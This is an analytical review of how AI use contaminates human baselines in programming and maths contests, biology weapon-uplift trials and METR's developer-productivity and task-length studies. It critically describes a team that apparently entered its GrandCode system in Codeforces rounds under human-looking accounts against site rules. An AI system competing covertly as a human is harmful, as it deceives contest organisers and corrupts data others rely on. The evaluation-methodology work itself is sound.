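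The published rules limited some of the machine's advantages. Under AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants had to wait five minutes between submissions, which limited how much feedback they could get from the judge, and could not submit from 22:00 to 08:00. Entrants could still work overnight, though, and an AI agent doesn't need to sleep. In the algorithm final, each wrong attempt added a five-minute penalty, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), but time only broke ties.

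OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals too, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) notes, and a sponsor has an interest in an impressive result. But it is hard to believe that covert human help explains the system's success on the two problems that none of the finalists solved, because anyone giving it the answers would have had to outperform twelve of the world's best programmers in the same seven hours.

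At the ICPC finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said its system received the problems in the same PDF format and had the same five hours as the students (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). Willison (2025) found that the system could run code but had no internet access. Google's entry ran remotely under the organisers' guidance, started ten minutes after the students, and solved 10 problems.

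A combination of models achieved the score of 12. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, which only tied the best team, and an unreleased model solved the last and hardest. OpenAI said that the system itself chose which answers to submit and needed nine submissions for the last problem. Under ICPC scoring, eight wrong attempts add 160 penalty minutes, but the system would still have placed first because ICPC ranks teams by problems solved and uses time only to break ties.

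OpenAI said it entered the official online track for AI systems at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), with the same time limits as the students, up to 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025) gave the students three tasks a day for two days, with five hours each day. The AI system's score would have placed sixth among 330 students. Pan and colleagues call this rank "simulated", which is reasonable because the system competed online while the students competed in person.

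The submission limit can change an AI entry's medal result. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a version of o1 trained for programming scored 213 points on that year's informatics olympiad with 50 submissions per problem, about the level of the middle contestant. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, enough for gold. OpenAI also calculated that 50 randomly chosen submissions would have averaged 156 points, so the scaffold's method of choosing among candidate programs added 57 points.

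### AI entries in open online rounds

The Tokyo company Sakana AI has entered its ALE-Agent in ordinary AtCoder heuristic contests, with the site's permission. The agent placed 21st out of about 1,000 entrants in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December 2025 it won a four-hour contest against 804 people. Sakana AI published the logs and reported that the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute, at a total cost of roughly $1,300.

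The people ALE-Agent beat were not an AI-free baseline, because AtCoder's rules at the time let them consult chatbots. The rules did not let them use the automated trial and error that ALE-Agent relies on, so the contest compared an unrestricted AI system with people whose use of AI was restricted. The win was also the agent's best result out of several. Its rating over all its contests is a fairer summary of its strength. Sakana AI calculates that rating at 2592, which would put the agent 66th among active users.

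The AI system GrandCode appears to have competed on Codeforces without permission from anyone there. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, describe how they entered it in three live rounds in March 2026, under the account names averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1. It finished first in all three. They acknowledge that the site has a policy against AI-generated content and removes accounts it suspects. They also say they waited until the human contestants had nearly finished before submitting their full set of solutions.

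Li and colleagues report two scores for each round. The first adds up what each solution earned when the team submitted it as soon as it was ready, ignoring penalties for repeated attempts. The second is the score of a single account that submitted everything, and it was 9% to 18% lower. The second is the better figure because it is an actual contest score, and it was still high enough to win. However, it may overstate the system's performance. If the early submissions came from other accounts, as the wording suggests, the team already knew which solutions were correct before submitting them from the main account.

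The paper also claims that GrandCode "consistently beats all human participants". Two of the three rounds were in Division 2, which is meant for lower-rated contestants. Only Round 1088 combined both divisions, so the claim about the strongest human programmers depends heavily on that round.

GrandCode contaminated the human data as well. Its three accounts appeared to belong to people, and anyone who had downloaded those standings as a human baseline would have counted an AI system as the best human. One such account per round barely changes anyone's rating, but if a dozen laboratories did the same, the top of the standings would be useless for comparing people with AI, and each laboratory would be measuring its system partly against the other laboratories' systems.

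### The mathematical olympiads

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, students write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six, which would have earned a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language that the systems could read, and some solutions took up to three days.

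DeepMind disclosed both the translation and the extra time. The translation was still human help, because putting a problem into a formal language requires a person to decide exactly what every phrase means. The extra time made the conditions unequal but wasn't human help.

Both shortcomings were gone by 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI said their systems read the official problems in natural language and worked within the students' time limits. Willison notes that neither system used tools. DeepMind also disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on olympiad mathematics. If staff finished preparing this material before they saw the exam problems, it is ordinary preparation, much like a coach's advice to a student.

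The olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Independent grading is useful, especially for proofs in prose, where a gap can be easy to miss. But graders can't tell from a proof whether anyone helped write or select it, so grading didn't settle the question of human involvement that the olympiad's president had raised.

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's olympiad problems. Seven of the 666 students also scored 100%. Later olympiads can show little more about how well AI does on these papers, because the systems can't score any higher. Organisers could still find out how much of the work is the AI's own by running the systems themselves, as First Proof's organisers did for research problems.

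### Live entries, parallel runs and later attempts

An official live entry, such as OpenAI's at the AtCoder finals, is the best evidence contests have produced. The organisers choose the problem, start the clock and judge the answers. The developer can't practise on the problem or try again after a failure, and a poor result is public. A parallel run like Google's at the ICPC finals is nearly as good if the organisers release the problems to the system and receive its answers directly. In both cases the developer's staff may be able to watch the system work, so an observer beside them would add more assurance than another referee.

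A developer who tests a system after the contest, without the organisers, controls almost every part of the test. The solutions may already be online, and nobody outside the company knows how many runs preceded the one it announced. Li and colleagues make this criticism of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose eighth place on Codeforces came from old problems. The criticism is fair, and GrandCode's own entries avoid it because the problems were new and the site's judge marked the answers immediately. They are therefore better evidence of speed and correctness than a later run would be, but they are no better as evidence of autonomy, because only the team knows what its members did during the rounds.

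Live entries do have a drawback, because the scoreboard can give each side information from the other's results. Contestants watch it to see which problems others have solved, so if an AI entry solves a very hard one early, people may waste an hour on it. One problem setter told Pan and colleagues about an on-site final where a leading AI company had entered an unreleased model as a team. To protect the human contestants, the organisers and the company agreed that for two hours the model would attempt only problems that people had already solved. This helped the model's side slightly by showing which problems were within reach, though the model solved only one of 13. Organisers can prevent both problems by keeping the AI's results off the public scoreboard, and the scoreboard hidden from the AI, until the contest ends.

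## Biology uplift trials

Companies and governments use biology uplift trials to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A finding of "no uplift" is reassuring only if the control participants worked without AI, so in these trials, unlike in a contest, most of the safeguards must be aimed at keeping AI out of the control arm.

### How Active Site separated the two arms

The most careful attempt so far is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Its 153 novices could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks with almost no guidance and could try each as many times as they liked. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence.

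Before randomisation, all participants took a four-hour course on using chatbots. This gave both arms the same training, but it also taught the control participants to use chatbots, which they then had to avoid.

| Measure | What it prevented | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied laptops and phones, with AI blocked on the devices and the network | Opening a chatbot during a session | A participant's own phone, for which the published methods give no rule |
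| Blocking AI summaries in search results | Accidental AI help | A new AI feature missing from the block list |
| Blocking email and messaging, and making forums read-only | Asking another person, who might ask an AI | Advice that someone had already posted |
| Separate rooms for the two arms | Copying or overhearing | Conversations outside the laboratory |
| A ban on studying the tasks between sessions | AI help at home | Anyone who ignored the ban |

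Active Site also restricted the AI arm, which could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI but no others. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so they could not block help that the trial was meant to measure.

Participants submitted their samples under code names. Two coordinators who didn't assess the results collected the samples and mixed those from both arms, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI. Blinding stops an assessor who expects uplift from marking one arm more generously, but it doesn't stop anyone from cheating.

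### What the control participants admitted

In an exit survey, Active Site asked the 76 control participants whether they had used an AI tool during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, and two said occasionally, which meant in at most a quarter of sessions. The other seven, who had withdrawn consent or lost contact with the researchers, gave no answer.

If all four users had relied on AI in a quarter of their sessions, AI would have been used in about 1.3% of the arm's sessions (4 × 25% ÷ 76). Two of them reported a single use, so the survey implies a figure closer to 0.7%. Both figures assume that the seven missing participants never used AI. If all seven had used it in every session, the share would be about 10%, and the measured uplift would be about a tenth too small by the formula given earlier. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four admitted users and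 reached the same conclusions.

The number of admissions is only a minimum for the number of users, however. If users admitted AI use at the same rate as in the Prolific experiment described earlier (11 of 31), four admissions would mean about 11 users. If none of them used AI in more than a quarter of their own sessions, less than 4% of all sessions would have involved AI. But people who hide AI use may well use it more than people who admit it, so the true share could be higher.

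The wording of the survey question is another weakness. Read literally, it covers any use of an AI tool over the eight weeks. Most participants were undergraduates, and it would be surprising if 65 of the 69 who answered had gone a summer without using a chatbot. They probably took the question to mean use during sessions or for the tasks. If they were thinking only of sessions, their answers are little evidence of what they did at home, where the ban on AI help was hardest to enforce.

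Active Site ran monitoring software to record the applications and websites participants used on the supplied devices. Hong and colleagues don't report how many times participants tried to reach AI sites. That count would have been a useful check on the survey, though it would have missed attempts on personal devices.

### Why low completion rates mattered more

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence. A one-sided test of whether AI helped gave a P-value of 0.759. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the control arm to 6.9 percentage points in favour of the AI arm.

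Contamination can't explain why the trial found no significant uplift, because with so few successes, even an uncontaminated control arm could hardly have produced a significant result. Suppose all five successful control participants succeeded only because they covertly used AI. Without that use, the comparison would have been four successes in the AI arm against none in the control arm, and the same test would have given a P-value of about 0.06, which is still not significant at the 5% level.

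Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people in each arm for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. They would have needed about 275 in each arm to detect the same proportional gain from a starting rate of 6.6%. If 1.3% of the control arm had covertly used AI, the original requirement would have risen only from 75 to 77.

By the researchers' own calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% of participants succeed, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

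The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. Subject specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm to succeed, a gap of 15 points. Contamination could shrink a true gap of that size to 6.9 points, the interval's upper limit, only if the share of the control arm using AI and the share of the AI arm not using it added up to at least 54%. Nothing in the compliance evidence suggests a figure near that. Two people in the AI arm (2.6%) left within 48 hours without using the AI tools, a higher rate than the AI use that control participants admitted. Others in the AI arm used the tools very little.

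Outcomes that more people reached are more informative. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm (P = 0.059). The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks, although those steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, they devised a model that pooled all five tasks, and used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

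Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). This result carries less weight because it excludes people who dropped out after randomisation and is one of several secondary results not adjusted for the number of tests.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that newer models gave more accurate advice. A trial with 2026 models might therefore find more uplift, even with the same control conditions.

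### Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based study

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer. The novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. SecureBio collaborated on the study with Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

Of the 57 participants, 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the coding tasks. Most of them completed one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI. The other 10 had no such background and answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI from one task to the next.

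The study relied mainly on instructions to keep the control group from using AI. The researchers told control participants not to use language models and to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. They logged model use on the study's own platform, but acknowledge that they can't rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most of the people doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't cover the 47 people who did the coding tasks, and a flat wage doesn't remove the temptation to make a hard question easier.

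When participants alternated between AI and no-AI tasks, AI help could also affect the no-AI results. A participant could learn some virology from a model on Monday and use it in a no-AI task on Tuesday. This would break no rule, but it would improve the control results and shrink the measured uplift. Assigning each person to only one condition avoids the problem but requires more people.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues did find one breach, the leakage of test data. A few participants discovered that questions from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more on other tests. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find few of its questions, and asked participants not to look at the answers. Stopping early was the stronger remedy because the researchers had no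 independent check that participants followed this request.

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats this. But 4.16 is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5.

This positive result is much less vulnerable to covert AI use than Active Site's null result, because such use by control participants would make the study underestimate the benefit of AI. If they had used AI on a tenth of their tasks and scored the AI group's 17% on them, their unaided accuracy would have been about 3.7% instead of 5%, and the true uplift about 13 points instead of 12. The correction could be larger if they copied answers straight from a strong model, since the best model working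 alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices with AI averaged 25%.

The comparison with experts is weaker. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts without it scored 22.2%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. The difference in time probably inflated the novices' lead, while any covert AI use by the experts would have reduced it.

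### The Los Alamos pilot and company trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five using ChatGPT and the internet, and five using the internet alone. The researchers kept participants apart and observed them, which should have made it difficult for the internet-only group to use a chatbot unnoticed.

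On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT and one of the five without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The groups were far too small for either difference to mean much.

Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, for instance by suggesting another prompt. The protocol allowed this, but it could hide the effect of AI. If an expert gets a control participant past an obstacle that ChatGPT would have solved, the control result improves. If an expert improves someone's prompt, the AI group's result reflects the expert's skill as well as the model's. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the control group's success rate does not reliably show what novices can do alone. The help made sense in a pilot meant to find where people struggle, but a trial meant to inform a safety decision should record each request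 for help and count the task as unaided only up to the first request.

AI companies have mostly run written exercises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant advantage over internet access. Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a hypothetical weapon, and the controls could use only "basic internet resources". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 people, two outside firms supplied the participants, and the accountancy firm Deloitte graded the plans.

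Independent grading is a strength, but groups this small make compliance both more important and harder to measure. In a control group of nine, one participant who secretly uses AI reduces the expected difference between groups by 11%. Even if all nine truthfully report following the rules, the rate of AI use among similar people could be as high as about 28%.

Anthropic (2025) also reported a laboratory study that found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did "surprisingly well", including the group with only the internet. In Active Site's study, by contrast, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence. Because the tasks were so easy in one study and so hard in the other, AI had little room to make a visible difference in either.

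More recent company trials have tested experts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 33-participant exercise in which biologists with AI earned an average of 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. If a fifth of the internet-only group had covertly used a similar model, the true gap would be about 0.34 instead of 0.27. The conclusion that AI helped would still hold, but covert use could keep the measured gain below a company's threshold.

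| Trial | How it kept controls from AI | Compliance evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Blocked AI on supplied devices and the network | Four of the 69 who answered an exit survey admitted use |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Gave instructions and logged use on the study platform | No estimate of use elsewhere |
| Los Alamos | Kept participants apart and observed them | No reported check for AI use |
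| Anthropic's planning trials | Limited controls to basic internet resources | None in the Future of Life Institute's summary |

### Supervised or remote?

Laboratory trials have to take place on site because novices can't safely do the work at home. Researchers can run computer-based tasks either in a supervised room or remotely.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to an account by one of its organisers published by METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant, or roughly $80 per hour of attendance. Scale AI and SecureBio paid participants $28 or $50 an hour, but those figures leave out staff and software. A supervised study of computer-based tasks would need no laboratory, so it should cost much less than the Active Site trial. The organiser identifies skilled staff, not money, as the main constraint.

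The AI models available to participants can change during a long trial. Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial, and the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Long trials also give participants more chances to use AI unobserved than a two-day exercise in a supervised room, which leaves them unsupervised for only one night. Active Site supervised participants for 20 hours a week and could only ask them to follow the rules for the other 148.

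Remote work is more realistic in some ways, because a real novice with AI could study at home and ask other people for help. Active Site barred both arms from doing either. These rules protected the control arm but probably also reduced the benefit of having AI. Participants may also have needed more practice with AI, since 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model. METR warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with the same models outside a study.

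The choice should depend on how people will use the result. Remote work with good logs may be enough to show that a large benefit exists, because covert AI use would normally make the benefit look smaller. A company that plans to cite a finding of no uplift to justify weaker safeguards should pay for supervision and for enough participants to detect a gain that would matter.

METR's account proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year. Reusing the 2025 control arm as a frozen baseline for each new AI arm would lose the benefit of randomisation, since people recruited in 2027 may differ in skill, motivation and what they have already learned from chatbots. It would also save only a modest amount of money, because most of the 2025 trial's costs were fixed. The 2025 results are more useful for choosing tasks of the right difficulty and calculating how many people the next trial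 needs.

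## Software trials and expert baselines when people will not work without AI

Active Site could ask its novices to work without AI because they were new to laboratory work and had no habit of using AI for it. Professional programmers are used to working with AI, and many now refuse to give it up for a study. Refusing doesn't break any rules, but it can distort a result more than cheating does.

### METR's early-2025 trial

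In METR's first developer trial, which ran between February and June 2025, 16 developers paid $150 an hour listed 246 tasks and forecast how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the developers recorded their screens for most of the work. Reviewers labelled 143 hours of this video, 29% of the total working time, noting what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, they found three cases of AI use, at least one apparently accidental.

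Three in 54 is a cheating rate of 5.6%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. Because the trial measured a ratio, the earlier correction applies to the logarithm of the times. It raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to 20% at the observed cheating rate, and to about 23% at the highest rate in that range. Cheating therefore can't explain the slowdown, and probably made it look slightly smaller.

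In 16.4% of the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, the developer never prompted a model. Developers were allowed to use as little AI as they liked. The 16.4% figure does not count AI autocomplete as prompting, though they used autocomplete on the vast majority of these tasks.

The screen recordings could not show whether someone used AI on a phone, and METR allowed search engines on the tasks where AI was forbidden, even though some search engines use AI. The recordings are still much better evidence than an exit survey, and few studies of professionals have anything like them.

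METR also checked for missing tasks. Developers failed to finish seven AI-forbidden tasks and six AI-allowed ones, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because they were too hard. Among developers who finished every assigned task, the slowdown was 21%, so missing tasks don't seem to have produced the result. But one participant later told METR that they probably wouldn't join another such trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

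### The follow-up

That objection had become common by the time METR began its second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, METR recruited 47 new ones, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. As mentioned earlier, task time changed by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). METR (2026) published the data in February and called them "an unreliable signal" of AI's effect on productivity.

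The main reason was the selection effect noted earlier. Some developers stayed out of the study, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks contributed to the problem.

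Other developers submitted tasks and then didn't finish them if METR forbade AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Abandoning a task is more damaging than withholding it beforehand, because it happens after randomisation and leaves different kinds of task in the two conditions. Suppose half the tasks take one hour without AI and half take three, and AI saves a quarter of the time on both. The averages are then 2 hours without AI and 1.5 with it. If developers abandon half of the three-hour tasks on which AI is forbidden, the average without AI falls to 1 hour 40 minutes, and the measured saving drops from 25% to 10%. The first trial's analysis adjusted for each developer's forecast of how long a task would take. A similar adjustment would help here, but only where developers had forecast that the abandoned tasks would be long.

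Times were also harder to measure than before. Developers who set an AI agent running often did something else until it finished, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, such as in how many tests they wrote. If they do more thorough work with AI, comparing times alone understates the benefit.

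METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This is probably right, but it depends on developers knowing where AI helps them, and those in the first trial wrongly expected it to save them time. If developers' judgement were still that poor, AI might help no more on the withheld tasks than on the rest. Their judgement has presumably improved with a year of practice and better tools, but the trial did not measure by how much.

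### How withheld tasks can halve a measured gain

Suppose each developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts the time per task to 85 minutes for seven of them and to 35 minutes for the other three, which are tedious jobs that an agent handles well.

| | Tasks | Average without AI | Average with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's work | 10 | 100 minutes | 70 minutes | 30% |
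| Tasks submitted to the trial | 7 | 100 minutes | 85 minutes | 15% |

If every developer withholds the three tedious tasks, the trial measures a saving of 15% when the true figure is 30%. Reviewing every recording would not reveal the error, and correcting for non-compliance would not fix it, because all the developers followed their instructions. A larger trial would only measure the 15% more precisely.

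The 15% correctly measures how much AI helps with tasks that developers are willing to do by hand. The error is presenting it as the effect on all their work.

A single large task can change the measured saving even more. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If a developer had one such task and nine ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 15%, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 17.3, a saving of 54%. A trial that excluded the large task would still measure 15%. However, the 54% includes 18 hours saved on the large task, and a developer without AI might never have started it, in which case AI didn't really save those hours.

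Researchers could limit the damage by asking developers to record every task they withhold. In the example with ten equal tasks, they would learn that 30% of the work was missing. If they assumed that AI helped with the missing tasks at least as much as with the others, they could conclude that the overall saving was between 15% and 40.5%. This range is wide, but it includes the true saving, which the trial's confidence interval may miss.

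### Human baselines for long tasks

People who supply a human baseline, like developers in an uplift study, must decide whether to work without AI, and they are asked to do so for longer. Going without AI for a week-long project is much more of a burden than going without it for a five-minute question.

| Task set | Could the people use AI? | How the evaluators checked | What AI use does to the comparison |
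|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Not the tools the rules disallowed | Screen and audio recordings | Undetected use usually makes tasks look shorter |
| RE-Bench | Yes | Nothing to enforce | Raises the score a model must reach |
| SWE-Marathon | Not applicable, as the task lengths are estimates | Not applicable | Depends on whether the estimator imagines an expert with AI |
| AppSci-Bench | Yes, Claude Code | Nothing to enforce | People's scores are not a measure of unaided skill |

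The first two sets supply most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Kwa and colleagues, METR recorded the participants' screens and audio, reviewed the recordings by hand, and discarded attempts that used disallowed AI tools. They don't say how many attempts METR discarded. METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants, which gave participants an incentive to use the disallowed tools.

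RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. Participants had eight hours for each and could use AI. METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours regardless of how people worked, so AI could not shorten the recorded times. AI use affected the pass mark instead, because a model succeeds only if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If people averaged 0.60 with AI but would have averaged 0.50 without it, a model scoring 0.55 would fail a task it should have passed. These seven tasks made up half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's original collection, so the effect falls on the long tasks, which matter most for measuring recent models.

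METR's staff supplied the times for the 66 shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds. Covert AI use is hardly a concern for these tasks, since typing the question into a chatbot would usually take longer than answering it.

Newer task sets mostly avoid timing unaided people. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 very large software tasks, each with a reference solution written by a person. The solutions show that the tasks are possible, but not how long they take. *BixBench3* (2026) notes that SWE-Marathon relies on experts' estimates for this, which range from 40 to 400 hours per task. Even if every task took only 40 hours, having three people do each one would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours behind METR's whole original collection. Someone given a 400-hour task would have to work full-time without AI for ten weeks.

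*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours and access to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The paper introduces these attempts as a response to the shortage of "non-AI baselines", which is misleading if readers take the phrase to mean people working without AI. The AI system scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks. This result helps in judging whether the system can replace a person who has a coding agent, which is the reason given earlier for using AI-equipped baselines, but it does not show whether the system would beat an unaided engineer. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.81 between human and AI scores across tasks. Some of this is because some tasks are harder than others, but the people's reliance on a model may also have contributed.

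*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found only a small set of benchmarks that reported human times.

### What this does to estimates of task length

Errors in the human times directly affect METR's time horizons, but in the earlier example, covert AI use by a fifth of the participants made the horizons only 13% too short. An error of that size would be well within the existing uncertainty. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

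The choice of people matters far more. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than to what someone familiar with the project could do.

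The most serious gap is in measured human times for the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 collection contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times. The other 26 have estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR mostly stopped participants at eight hours and let them abandon tasks on which they weren't making progress. This gave them little chance to produce longer measurements. METR also counted only successful attempts, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

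Expert estimates of task times avoid contamination from participants using chatbots, but experts who now work with AI every day may not remember how long tasks took without it. If they unconsciously allow for some AI help, their estimates will be too low. Timing new participants risks the opposite error, because the loss of practice mentioned earlier would make the tasks seem longer.

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and the horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. Getting the last doubling wrong changes the average pace by less than a tenth.

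However, the same author passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, doubling three times, or once every four months. If the tasks rated at eight hours really take 16, the horizon doubled four times, or once every three months. If they really take four hours, it doubled twice, or once every six months. All three readings fit the same model results but give very different forecasts for the following year.

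The problem has grown as models have improved. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### METR's alternatives

METR proposed several replacements for its trial design. The first is shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for months may do so for two days, and it would be practical for researchers to supervise developers for that long. But two days is too short for the projects on which agents may help most.

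Higher pay should bring some people back, but perhaps not those who value AI most. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. That is about $3,600 for someone earning $150,000 a year. METR considers this weak evidence because people often answer such questions badly. But half the respondents named a higher figure, presumably because they believe AI helps them more, so an offer of $3,600 would first recruit people who believe it helps them less.

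Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from withholding the ones they dislike, but they could still refuse to join, or give up once they learned that they had to work without AI. It would also sacrifice the first trial's main strength, that developers worked on projects they knew well. Earlier trials with set tasks had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster, and METR suspected that these results differed from its own partly because the code was simpler and unfamiliar.

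METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. Developers would then have no reason to withhold tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, though those in the no-AI group could still put off the ones they would least like to do that way. METR expects this design to lead to more refusals, and it also makes the trial less precise. The follow-up had about 14 tasks per developer. If a fifth of the variation in task times came from differences between developers, 800 tasks assigned in blocks of 14 would give about the same precision as 220 tasks assigned individually.

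The fourth option is to let people use AI and study what they do with it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. The paper calls this a "soft upper bound", partly because the transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI. In a sample of eight finished pieces of work, the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI.

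The transcripts also showed a weakness in METR's original trials, which had timed developers on one task at a time. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average. The researcher suggests letting participants in future trials work on several tasks at once.

Later estimates of the effect of AI on technical work now differ enormously.

| Evidence | Estimate | Likely error |
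|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up trial | Returning developers 1.22 times as fast, new recruits 1.04 times | Too low, as people withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most |
| METR's transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks done with Claude Code | Too high, as people chose tasks that suited AI |
| METR's survey | 3 times as fast, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value | Probably too high, as people overrate AI's help |

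The trial and the transcripts have errors in opposite directions, both because people sort their tasks by how well AI handles them. The true figure may lie between the two estimates, but they aren't formal bounds because they describe different people at different times.

The survey's distinction between speed and value is worth keeping, because a researcher who builds an attractive dashboard in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time on something that may hardly matter. The answers deserve less trust. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined the seven respondents with the most extreme answers. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

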